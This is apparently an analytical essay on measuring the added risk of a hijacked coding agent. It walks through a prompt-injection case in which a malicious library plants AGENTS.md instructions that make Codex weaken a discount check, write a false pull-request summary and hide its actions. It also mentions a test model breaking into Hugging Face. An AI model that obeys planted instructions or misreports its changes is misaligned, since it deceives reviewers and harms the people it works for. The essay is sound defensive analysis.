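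Not long after the report about running commands through a component, Microsoft received an even weaker one, in which the victim downloads a script that deletes all his files. Chen doesn't say how common such reports are, but each takes time from engineers who could be fixing serious flaws. If a team had to estimate the added likelihood of harm for every report, many of the estimates would take far more than five days, and the team would often lack the data to make them.

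Published rules also make decisions predictable. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted its Windows criteria to clarify how it assesses risk and to set expectations about which flaws it would fix. A researcher who reads the list can avoid spending a month on an attack that Microsoft won't accept, and two researchers with the same finding should get the same answer. When Wiz reported essentially the same finding to six vendors, three fixed it, two only acknowledged it, and one rejected it.

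A strict rule can also save engineers from repairs that achieve little. On an unprotected laptop, a program running as the developer can rewrite AGENTS.md. If OpenAI made that file read-only for other programs, the attacker's program could still change the agent's settings, fake the output of the tests or replace the agent's software with its own copy. OpenAI could spend years blocking these methods and barely limit the attacker, because each one lets him do things he can already do without the agent.

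That argument depends on where the attacker's code is running. In an offline container, the agent gives him things he can't get otherwise, so a repair would take something away from him. The rule gives the wrong answer only if the triager assumes that code execution means the same thing in both places. Microsoft's team avoided that kind of assumption in 2010 by spending its five days looking for any version of Windows in which the finder's program could have gained privileges it didn't already have.

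## How do threat models represent the conversion?

Writing out the steps between code execution and what the agent gives an attacker makes it easier to judge whether code execution already includes it. Teams do this through threat modelling. They go through a system, ideally while still designing it, and list what attackers could do to it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against AI agents from a non-profit foundation for software security, uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. None of them covers what the attacker could have done anyway. Some threat modelling methods can still answer this, because they record what the attacker has at each step.

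### What each step requires and provides

*A Requires/Provides Model for Computer Attacks* (Templeton and Levitt, 2000) describes an attack as a series of steps, each of which requires some attacker capabilities and provides others. Security software at the time mostly looked for fixed sequences of known events, so an attacker could evade it by changing one event. In the requires/provides model, only the result of a step matters to the next one. For example, a step that requires a password can follow either guessing the password or finding it in a file. An analyst can therefore connect steps that nobody has yet seen together.

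The Codex attack has four main steps. The last two columns of the table below show whether a malicious library in the shop's project could get the same result without redirecting the agent.

| Step | Requires | Provides | Library alone, on the laptop | Library alone, in the offline container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant instructions | Code execution, with permission to write in the project folder | Control of AGENTS.md | Yes | Yes |
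| Redirect the agent | Control of AGENTS.md, an agent that reads it, and a model that obeys | Influence over the agent, and so the use of its model | Largely, by calling another model | No |
| Change the code | Influence over the agent, and the agent's permission to edit | A change under the agent's identity | Yes, since it can edit files and enter any author's name | Usually, since its edits leave in the agent's pull request |
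| Misdescribe the change | Influence over whichever model writes the summary | A false summary | Yes, with the developer's GitHub login | Not directly |

The second step is the conversion, and the attacker controls only the first of its three requirements. The other two are that the agent reads the file in time and that the model follows the instructions in it. The model may follow them on one run and refuse on the next, but a table like this can only show a requirement as met or unmet.

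### Attack graphs

An attack graph combines many such series of steps in one diagram. Its nodes are either conditions, such as "the attacker can write to AGENTS.md", or actions. Arrows lead from each condition to the actions that need it, and from each action to the conditions it creates. The graph can therefore show alternative routes to the same result. In NVIDIA's test, for example, either the agent's own wording or its comment to the summarizing model could lead to the false summary.

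Most attack graphs assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses a capability once he has it. This makes the graphs much easier to analyse. If there are 20 possible capabilities, a program can work out everything the attacker can reach in at most 20 rounds, because each round either adds a capability or ends the search. If he can lose capabilities, the program may have to consider every combination of the 20, and there are over a million combinations.

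Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, drop the assumption, which they say almost all earlier work made. They show that the question of whether any attack path exists then becomes PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists expect to be very slow to solve in the worst case. Their tool relies on planning software built for large problems of this kind. In its notation, if s is the set of facts that hold before an action, the set that holds afterwards is

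(s \ del) ∪ add

where del contains the facts that the action makes false and add the ones it makes true. In a monotonic graph, del is always empty.

A monotonic graph assumes that an attacker never loses a capability once they have it, so it misrepresents Codex's cloud container. By default, a malicious library that can reach the network during set-up loses that access before the agent starts work. The graph would show the library keeping its access, so the attacker would appear not to need the agent's model.

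Let K₀ be everything the attacker can do at the start, K₁ everything he can do after the first step, and so on. Monotonicity means that K₀ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₂, so each set contains the one before it and the attacker may still gain something at every step. A triager who applies the hatchway test to the Codex attack makes the stronger assumption that K₀ = K₁ = K₂. Code execution then already includes every later node in the graph, so a single node would represent the attack equally well.

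For the laptop, the table almost fully supports this. The main exception is a service that only the agent can open, such as the shop's customer support system, which would need another row in the table.

In the offline container, the assumption fails at the second step, because the library has no other way to use a capable model. The third step mostly supports the triager, so someone looking only at the changed code would probably find nothing wrong with the assumption. The fourth step is less certain than the second, because a comment the library itself put into the source code might also have misled the summarizing model.

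Two recent attack graphs for AI agents start from text instead. In an example from *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, an attacker controls a web page, and the model reads it and issues a malicious command that changes a system file. *ATAG* (2025) generates graphs from rules. One rule classifies an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes in outside input, its model has a particular weakness, and no filter cleans the input. In both works, the attacker's stated starting point is control of content, so we can learn little from these examples about an attacker who already has code execution. An analyst could add a rule to *ATAG* for that case.

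### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own folder so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it and Tymshare lost its billing information.

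The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy called it a confused deputy. The term now covers any program whose legitimate authority is used by someone who lacks that authority.

In the offline container, Codex fits this description. The library has no authority to write the pull request summary or query the model, but the agent can do both and does so on the library's behalf. Codex is also harder to fix than the compiler, because the developer's request and the text of AGENTS.md reach the model under the same label. On the laptop, the agent would be a deputy only if it had access to something like the support system, since the library otherwise has more authority than the agent.

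OWASP defines the problem slightly differently, as one that arises when an agent has higher privileges than its user. That definition wouldn't cover the Codex attack. The shop developer has more authority than her agent and isn't trying to misuse it, so the relevant comparison is between the agent's authority and the library's. The guide's advice to check that whoever submits a prompt has authority for the requested action wouldn't stop the attack either, because the developer has that authority.

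Hardy's own remedy was for programs to refer to files by tokens instead of names. Each token would both identify a file and authorise its use. Hardy calls such a token a capability, which is a much narrower sense of the word than in "attacker capability". The compiler would have one token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it could not confuse the two authorities.

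A similar arrangement would help with the support system, because an agent adding a delivery option doesn't need a token for customers' complaints. It would do little about the false summary, because the hijacked agent writes it where a summary is supposed to go, unlike Tymshare's compiler, which wrote to the wrong file.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist, devised by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in 1999, that is named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The five-minute pause could count as denial of service, but tampering, repudiation and elevation of privilege are more useful for judging what the agent adds.

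Tampering means changing data or code without authorisation. The library tampers with AGENTS.md, and the agent then tampers with the shop's source code. An analyst would mark both changes as tampering, although the library could have changed the source code directly.

Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because no record proves otherwise. Here the agent does help the attacker. If the library edits the discount check itself inside the container, the edit appears in the agent's pull request but not in the log of tool calls, so an investigator who compares the two has reason to suspect another program. If the hijacked agent makes the edit, both records correctly show that the agent did it, and comparing them gives no reason to suspect the library.

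The instructions that NVIDIA planted could also have helped hide the source of the change. They required the pull request to contain only the changes for the pause. The new AGENTS.md was not yet tracked by version control, so an agent that obeyed would leave it behind in the container. Once the container was gone, an investigator would have the agent's change but not the file that prompted it, unless a log contained its text.

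Elevation of privilege means gaining permissions one is not supposed to have. On the laptop, the library gains almost none. In the container, whether it gains any depends on what counts as a permission. The library still runs under the same account and can open the same files, so an analyst who counts only operating-system permissions would leave this category blank, while one who also counts the power to write in the agent's name would mark it.

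OWASP considers STRIDE too rooted in traditional vulnerabilities to use for AI without extending it, and points to MAESTRO, an extension that divides an agentic system into layers. More categories would help an analyst notice more threats, but the analyst would still give the library the same mark for tampering with or without the agent.

### What the catalogues record

Security teams also work from catalogues of known threats. OWASP's guide lists 17 threats to agents, and the Codex attack fits at least four of them: goal manipulation, repudiation, human manipulation and supply chain compromise. Each has a description and a set of mitigations, but the guide's summary table has no column for the attacker's starting capability. Under goal manipulation, for example, it groups prompt injection, compromised data sources and malicious tools, though these require very different access. The guide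 also has questions to help readers find the threats that apply to them, starting with whether the agent plans its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory, but the answers would be the same for any attacker.

The supply chain entry comes closest to giving a starting point. According to the entry, a compromised component could let an attacker manipulate the agent, obtain data or run code. It presents these as alternatives, so it doesn't address whether an attacker who can run code gains anything by also manipulating the agent. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP says it plans more research on "the compounding agentic effect on supply-chain threats". This is very close to what OpenAI asked NVIDIA in July 2025.

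OWASP also publishes a shorter list of the ten most serious risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and pairs most of the risks with a real incident. The Codex attack would come under at least three of them: agent goal hijack, supply chain vulnerabilities, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents, in which polished explanations lead someone to approve a harmful action. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the confused deputy appears as an example under a fourth, identity and privilege abuse. The headings describe what goes wrong with the agent, although the incidents give some indication of where attackers start. EchoLeak, the goal hijack incident, involved hidden prompts that made an AI assistant leak data, but a malicious library that hijacked an agent would come under the same heading.

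MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry closest to the Codex attack is *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, in which the attacker changes an agent's configuration files, perhaps to plant covert instructions or switch off human approval. The change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the files. The entry doesn't list the access the attacker needs first. He might have a program on the developer's laptop, or he might only have persuaded a colleague to accept a pull request containing the altered file.

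A second entry, MITRE's *AI Agent*, covers attackers who use an agent on the victim's system to fetch and carry out their commands. They may instruct it not to report what it does, as in NVIDIA's planted file. The entry specifies where the agent is but not what the attackers could do beforehand, since they may take control through prompt injection and keep it by modifying the configuration. A third entry, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers attackers who get a model to store instructions in its memory or who rely on earlier messages in a conversation. This separates attacks that change files from attacks that work through the model's context, which roughly indicates the access each requires.

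ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three grades. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, NVIDIA's test supports a grade of "demonstrated". The worms that Tenable described, which added start-up commands to coding agents' settings, support a grade of "realized". But a single incident is enough for that grade, even if the attacker's program could have done the same harm without the agent.

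Academic surveys classify attacks in other ways. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, places 116 papers on a grid of seven agent-system layers and four time classes. The layers include memory, tool execution and the surrounding software ecosystem. The time classes range from attacks within one model call to those that lie dormant in the model's training data. Chu uses the grid to show where defences belong, arguing that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

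The grid shows which part of the system an attack targets and how long it takes, but not what the attacker could do at the start, so a planted web page and a malicious library could fall in the same cell if both hijack the agent through its tools. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool-execution layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which presumably means that the agent gives a stranger's text the authority of the person it works for. This finding recalls Hardy's compiler. The search method also left out nearly all vendor advisories and red-team reports, so it would probably have missed an account like NVIDIA's.

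### Many paths to one harm

Suppose an analyst lists the ways a malicious library on the developer's laptop could weaken the discount check. The library could edit the source file or have an outside model write the edit. It could also plant instructions in AGENTS.md, change the agent's settings, or fake a failed test so that the agent "repairs" a working check. If each of these five paths matches two or three catalogue entries, her report will contain at least ten threats.

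The shop can still lose the same money only once. Three of the five paths run through the agent, so a score that adds up paths would attribute most of the danger to the agent. But the attacker needs only one path and will probably choose the easiest. Closing the three that use the agent would barely hinder him on the laptop, since the other two would remain open.

The analyst can also make the opposite mistake by defining the harm too broadly. If the final node in her graph is "the attacker changes the discount check", the library can reach it alone in the offline container, and the agent appears to add nothing. If the node is "the attacker changes the discount check without breaking the shop, and a colleague approves", the library may not be able to reach it alone. Both descriptions are accurate, and the requires/provides model doesn't determine which to use.

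It is more useful to draw the graph twice, with and without the arrow from AGENTS.md to the agent. The agent has to stay in both versions, since without Codex there would be no container and no pull request. Podder and colleagues built their tool to make such comparisons on computer networks. It looks for changes that leave the attacker with no path to the target or raise the cost of the cheapest path.

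With the arrow deleted, the attacker can still reach the discount check on the laptop with about the same effort. In the container, if the shop's code is private, the attacker may no longer be able to make an edit that fits the code well. This comparison shows which harms depend on the hijacked agent, but estimating how often the hijack would succeed requires a probability for each step.

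## What baseline do dangerous-capability evaluations use?

Before releasing a model, AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Evaluators can learn little from the result until they decide what the attacker could have done without the model. For example, a model may correctly answer questions about dangerous viruses, but the same answers may be in a textbook.

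### Six parts of an assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted threat modelling to make this comparison explicit in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Critics feared that open models, which anyone can download and run, would help criminals. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much help these models gave beyond closed models or older tools such as web search.

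Their framework has six parts. Applied to the online shop, with a malicious library running beside the agent in an offline container, it looks like this:

| Part | The hijacked agent |
|---|---|
| Threat identification | The library's author wants to weaken the discount check in a private project he has never read. His code can write to AGENTS.md. |
| Existing risk | Without the agent's help, the library can edit files by fixed rules, but it may break the shop or make an edit that looks odd. |
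| Existing defences | A scanner may catch the library before anyone installs it, and a reviewer may catch the edit in the diff. |
| Evidence of marginal risk | NVIDIA showed that a hijack can work, but not that it achieves more than the library alone. |
| Ease of defence | Making AGENTS.md read-only would close this route. The library could still plant text in the output of the tests. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Nobody has published how often the model obeys. The analysis also assumes that the library has no network access. |

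The hatchway test covers roughly the first four parts but not the fifth. Under that test, a triager who finds a small added risk has no reason to ask how long removing it would take.

The second part requires choosing a baseline to subtract. Kapoor and colleagues usually compare with the status quo, but they also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The shop could compare its agent with having no agent, which would help it decide whether to adopt one. OpenAI would learn more by comparing the agent with an otherwise identical one that ignores the planted file, because the difference is the risk a fix could remove.

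Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to examine seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could show an increased risk by itself, not that the studies were wrong. NVIDIA's test cannot show an increased risk by itself either.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through their own example, using open models to find software flaws automatically, and in February 2024 they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

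They also stated the assumptions behind that judgement: defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That last assumption looks much less safe now. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model, given the right tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't refute a conclusion about open ones, but it does mean that estimates of marginal risk should state when they were made.

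### OpenAI's two baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the company's policy for deciding which model capabilities are dangerous enough to track and what safeguards a model needs before release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

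OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "net new". A harm is net new if nobody could currently cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI (the most advanced models). As an example of such a baseline, OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

The criterion takes account of scale, cost and the kind of attacker. A harm may be net new if a model enables a novice to make a weapon, even if a government laboratory could already make it. Similarly, a model reaches the level called High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

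Raymond Chen's question about what the attacker could already do doesn't account for cost in this way. Suppose a petty criminal wants to make a tailored change to each of 1,700 private projects, the number of victims in the Nx attack. In 2021 this was possible by hiring programmers to study every project, but he could not have come close to affording it. That would be enough to make the result net new.

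The criterion also leaves frontier AI out of the baseline. Four months after publishing it, OpenAI responded to NVIDIA's report on Codex by counting existing inference APIs among the things an attacker could already use. Under the net-new criterion, malware that calls a model through such an API is part of the added risk. The two positions don't contradict each other, because the framework is for choosing which dangers to watch, while triage of the report was for deciding whether to change a product. But if an attack needs an AI model and could use almost any, its risk counts as new under the framework and as already present in triage.

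OpenAI uses different reference points for other model capabilities. Its High threshold for cybersecurity refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger operations, but doesn't specify a year. For AI research, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

A separate clause, headed "Marginal risk", puts frontier AI back into the baseline. Another developer might release a system that reaches the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. The world would then be more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards would prevent less. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, under three conditions:

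- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

Two of these conditions, unlike the duty to acknowledge the change, become easier to meet the worse the other developer behaves. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, weakening the safeguards on a second one adds less to the overall risk, and a company can easily remain more protective than a rival with almost no protections.

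OpenAI has been planning to replace this framework. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), the company said on 18 August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

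No successor to Version 2 seems to have appeared in the following weeks. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework, the first of its models to reach that level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices. These practices centre on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. Version 2 is therefore still the best guide to how OpenAI chooses a baseline.

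OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It supplements the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation". The newer document covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It keeps the 2021 baseline for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons.

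For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes the lowest tier partly as help equivalent to "publicly available resources", again without giving a year. Those resources now include capable models that anyone can download. If evaluators count these models, the baseline for cyberattacks rises as more capable open models are released, while the baseline for biological weapons stays at its 2021 level.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

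Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) also uses thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protections. In the September 2025 version, the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks referred to the "additional expected harm" that would result from a model's uplift. This is effectively marginal risk, but the phrase does not specify the baseline.

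Google DeepMind (2025) said that its assessments end with an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, tracked capability levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this an improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This criticism applies especially to the baseline, because two evaluators can agree on everything a model does in a test and still disagree about how much of it an attacker could have got elsewhere. An outsider who sees only the final decision cannot tell which assumption it rests on.

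Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) deals with competitors more openly, in an appendix on commitments related to them. The idea predates the appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with version 3.0, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

Version 3 also introduced regular Risk Reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these should give the overall picture every three to six months, even when a model poses an absolute risk but adds little marginal risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Readers can then see both the absolute and the marginal risk. Under OpenAI's marginal risk clause, the public would learn that the company had adjusted its safeguards, but the clause does not require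 the company to publish an estimate of the total remaining risk.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI values the Risk Reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, using competitors as a baseline will have changed that baseline, because each company's models are part of every other company's baseline. A company that relaxes its safeguards because its rivals are careless also gives those rivals a reason to relax theirs.

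### How evaluators measure uplift

The most direct method is an experiment in which some people have the model and others don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one conducted in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet and AI models or only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

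The main outcome was the share of people who completed the core tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with AI and 6.6% in the group without it. That was four or five people in each group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or multiplied them by about 2.6.

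The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence that they gave no help, and it doesn't establish what current models would do. Its baseline also differs from OpenAI's, because the control group had the internet of 2025 rather than the tools of 2021. That difference is probably small for laboratory techniques that have been taught for decades, but it could be large in software, where new attack tools appear every month.

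Few evaluators can afford to train 153 people for every new release, so they often compare models with one another instead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Two months later Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend from earlier models. It was unclear whether the model was also more useful in practice for finding flaws.

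Epoch AI's result measures uplift in time. If the trend had continued, some model would have reached Mythos's level of exploitation about seven months later. This suggests how long restricting Mythos might matter before other models catch up.

But a model's lead over the trend is a poor measure of how much it helps an attacker who would otherwise have no AI. A model exactly on the trend would be zero months ahead, yet it could still be far more useful to a criminal than anything he had in 2021. The trial and the review both use the word "uplift", but the trial measures it against people without AI and the review measures it against the AI that people already expected, so their results can't be compared directly.

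### When the baseline moves

Suppose an attacker using the tools of 2021 has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain company, and each new model makes him 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did. The first model raises his chance to 2.4%, which an evaluator might reasonably call a small increase. After ten models, his chance is over 12%, about six times what it was with the 2021 tools. All ten models would pass if the developers' rule were to accept any increase of less than 25% relative to the previous release.

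Several developers can produce this result together even if none of them releases ten models. Each has to show only that its new model is no more than slightly better than the best one a rival already offers. All of these statements may be true, but no developer has to account for the sixfold increase.

OpenAI used both a fixed and a moving baseline when it first released an open model in its gpt-oss series. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the High threshold for biological risk. That comparison uses a fixed baseline because the threshold refers to 2021.

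A baseline of other open models changes as new models are released. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to release the model. The next developer could then include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

Inference APIs had the same effect on the Codex report. In 2021, attackers could not have bought a model able to tailor a change to a shop's code. By 2025 they could, so a hijacked agent on an online laptop added little. As outside models improve, the agent will add even less, while the shop's total risk from AI-assisted sabotage keeps growing. A vendor of coding agents can truthfully say that its product adds little risk because attackers could use APIs instead, and an API provider can say the same because of open models.

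A restriction can prevent only the harm that people would not cause by other means, so anyone who ignores the alternatives will overstate what it achieves. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with an attack, and its developer's safeguards stop 90 of them. If there is no other suitable model, all 90 go without help. If 80 of them switch to a comparable model without safeguards, only ten go without help, but the safeguards inconvenience just as many honest customers as in the first case.

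The reply is right about the safeguards, but it doesn't address how dangerous the world has become. Ten criminals get the help they want in the first case, and 90 do in the second. A developer deciding whether to keep one safeguard needs the baseline of today's alternatives. A government deciding whether the growth of AI as a whole calls for a response needs a fixed baseline, as does a developer that wants to notice when its small increases in risk have added up.

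The reply also depends on whether the alternative is available to the particular attacker. A library in an offline container can't reach any of the models on the market. Some alternatives are also temporary. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall the copies, whereas a company that offers a closed model can restrict or block access. An open model therefore belongs in the baseline permanently, while a closed one belongs there only as long as its provider keeps serving people like the attacker.

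An alternative can also be less of a substitute than it looks, because some attackers keep to their habits. Some of the 90 criminals in the example gave up, although they could have downloaded a comparable model. Evaluators who assume that every attacker will switch at once make the same error as a triager who assumes that a program will do everything its permissions allow.

### The attacker's model and the victim's

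In the laboratory trial, the novices used the models themselves. Most thresholds in the developers' frameworks also describe what a model gives to its user, who may be one of several "novice actors", an expert or a small organisation. In these cases the attacker is a customer or has downloaded the model. In the Codex case, the attacker takes over a model that someone else is using, which changes several parts of the evaluation.

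The model that evaluators should test depends on whether the attacker can choose it. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available software around it, to approximate the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. That makes sense for an attacker who can choose a model and spend weeks learning to get past its refusals. But a hijacker has to work with the victim's choice of model and settings, including any refusals, as the Nx attacker found.

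For a hijacker, an uplift test probably overstates what the model contributes and leaves out what he gains from the victim. The shop's agent can open the customer support system, and colleagues expect its pull requests. Participants in an uplift test don't get this access or trust by logging in to a model. A rather weak model could score close to zero and still be valuable to hijack because of where it is deployed.

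The safeguards don't transfer well either. OpenAI considers disasters caused by malicious users separately from those caused by misaligned models, which cause harm on their own. It lists three arguments a developer might make about malicious users: the model refuses to help them, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

Access checks, monitoring and model refusals are all weaker against a hijacker. Checking who has access does not exclude him, because the account belongs to an honest customer. Monitors have more trouble picking out his instructions because they arrive in the middle of the customer's ordinary work. His request to remove a discount check is harmful because of who is making it, but a model has no general reason to refuse such a request, since the shop's owner may well want the check gone.

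Safeguards against a misaligned model fit the hijacked agent better, even though the agent pursues a human attacker's goal. Restricted permissions and a separate system that monitors the agent's actions both limit the damage it can do, whatever its goal. But one argument on OpenAI's list is that the model reliably follows instructions from its user or the system. Codex's model receives AGENTS.md under the same label as the user's request, so it could follow its instructions faithfully and still be working for the attacker.

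OpenAI still divides the subject into misuse and misalignment, which the headings of its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) list as the two things to protect against when a model is released. A hijacked agent has elements of both, so a team responsible for only one could reasonably think the case belonged to the other.

Some of the relevant model capabilities appear in an unexpected part of the frameworks. Under loss of control, OpenAI gives the example of a model that can insert subtle flaws "that survive expert review". The concern there is a model that does this by itself, but someone who writes a malicious library would want the shop's agent to do the same. A model that reaches this tier would therefore be more useful to a hijacker if he could get it to obey. That may be harder, because a more capable model may be better at recognising that a file is not from its user.

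The baseline also depends on whether the attacker is the user or has hijacked the agent. If the attacker is the user, evaluators can take the model away, as Hong and colleagues did for half their novices. If the agent has been hijacked, as in the two attack graphs, they have to keep the agent and remove only the attacker's control of it.

These evaluations would not cover a harm on the shop's scale anyway. In the invented example of the two reviewers, an attack with falsified records had an expected cost of $6,000. Repeated at 1,700 shops, it would cost about $10 million, which is one hundredth of the $1 billion in OpenAI's newer framework and a far smaller fraction of the figure in the older one. A hijacked agent at a company whose software runs in hospitals or power stations could do much more damage. The frameworks leave out smaller attacks because they are meant for larger disasters,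 so the omission is not evidence that smaller attacks add no risk.

Developers' access restrictions can make hijacking an agent more attractive. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI lists this kind of vetting among its safeguards. An attacker who can already run code on an ordinary developer's laptop gains little by hijacking her agent, because he can call a similar model himself. But if the laptop belongs to someone at one of the selected organisations, the agent may run on a better model than he could get elsewhere. Converting code execution into control of that agent would then give him use of the model as well as the files he could already reach.

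## How can the added risk be measured?

An analyst can see which harms depend on a hijacked agent by deleting the arrow in an attack graph that represents the agent converting one capability into another. To measure the added risk, the analyst also has to estimate how often each route succeeds and how much harm each success causes.

### A formula for one attempt

The attacker's starting capability has to stay fixed throughout. Suppose he has a malicious library running in the online shop's project and wants to weaken the discount check. He can get there by several routes, some of which use the developer's agent. The expected loss from a route is its chance of success multiplied by the cost of a success, and he will presumably take the route that does the most damage. So:

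marginal risk = expected loss by his best route with the agent present − expected loss by his best route without it

Adding an agent rarely closes the attacker's other routes, so the measured added risk should not fall below zero. It is exactly zero when the attacker's best route doesn't involve the agent, no matter how easy the agent is to hijack.

The chance that a route succeeds breaks down into three parts:

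chance of success = chance that the step works × chance that the change suits the project × chance that review misses it

The step works if the script runs, the outside model returns a response, or the developer's agent follows the attacker's instructions. The change suits the project if it does the intended harm without breaking anything that would reveal it. Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, so the last one covers only working changes that reach a reviewer.

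*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds and the damage per success. The marginal risk is the difference between the result for attackers with AI and the result for attackers with little or none.

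That baseline would be wrong for a hijacked agent, because an attacker with a network connection can use AI without access to the victim's. But Murray and colleagues also count attackers and attempts, which the formula for a single attempt leaves out. If hijacking agents became easy enough to attract more attackers, the total risk would rise even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

### An invented example

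The figures below are invented. They compare the fixed script, the malware that calls its own model, and the hijacked agent, all starting from the same malicious library.

| Route | Step works | Change suits the project | Review misses it | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 100% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Malware that calls its own model | 90% | 65% | 10% | 5.85% |
| Hijacked agent with a false summary | 60% | 70% | 25% | 10.5% |

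The script always runs, but four out of five of its edits fail or break something because its author has never seen the shop's code. The agent is the least reliable at the first step because it fails to follow instructions 40% of the time. It makes up for this at review, where its false summary raises the pass rate for harmful changes from 10% to 25%.

The hijacked agent's chance of success is 8.5 percentage points higher than the script's and 4.65 points higher than the malware's. If the reviewers ignored the summary and missed only 10% of the agent's changes, its chance would fall to 4.2%, and it would add nothing for an attacker who could use the malware instead.

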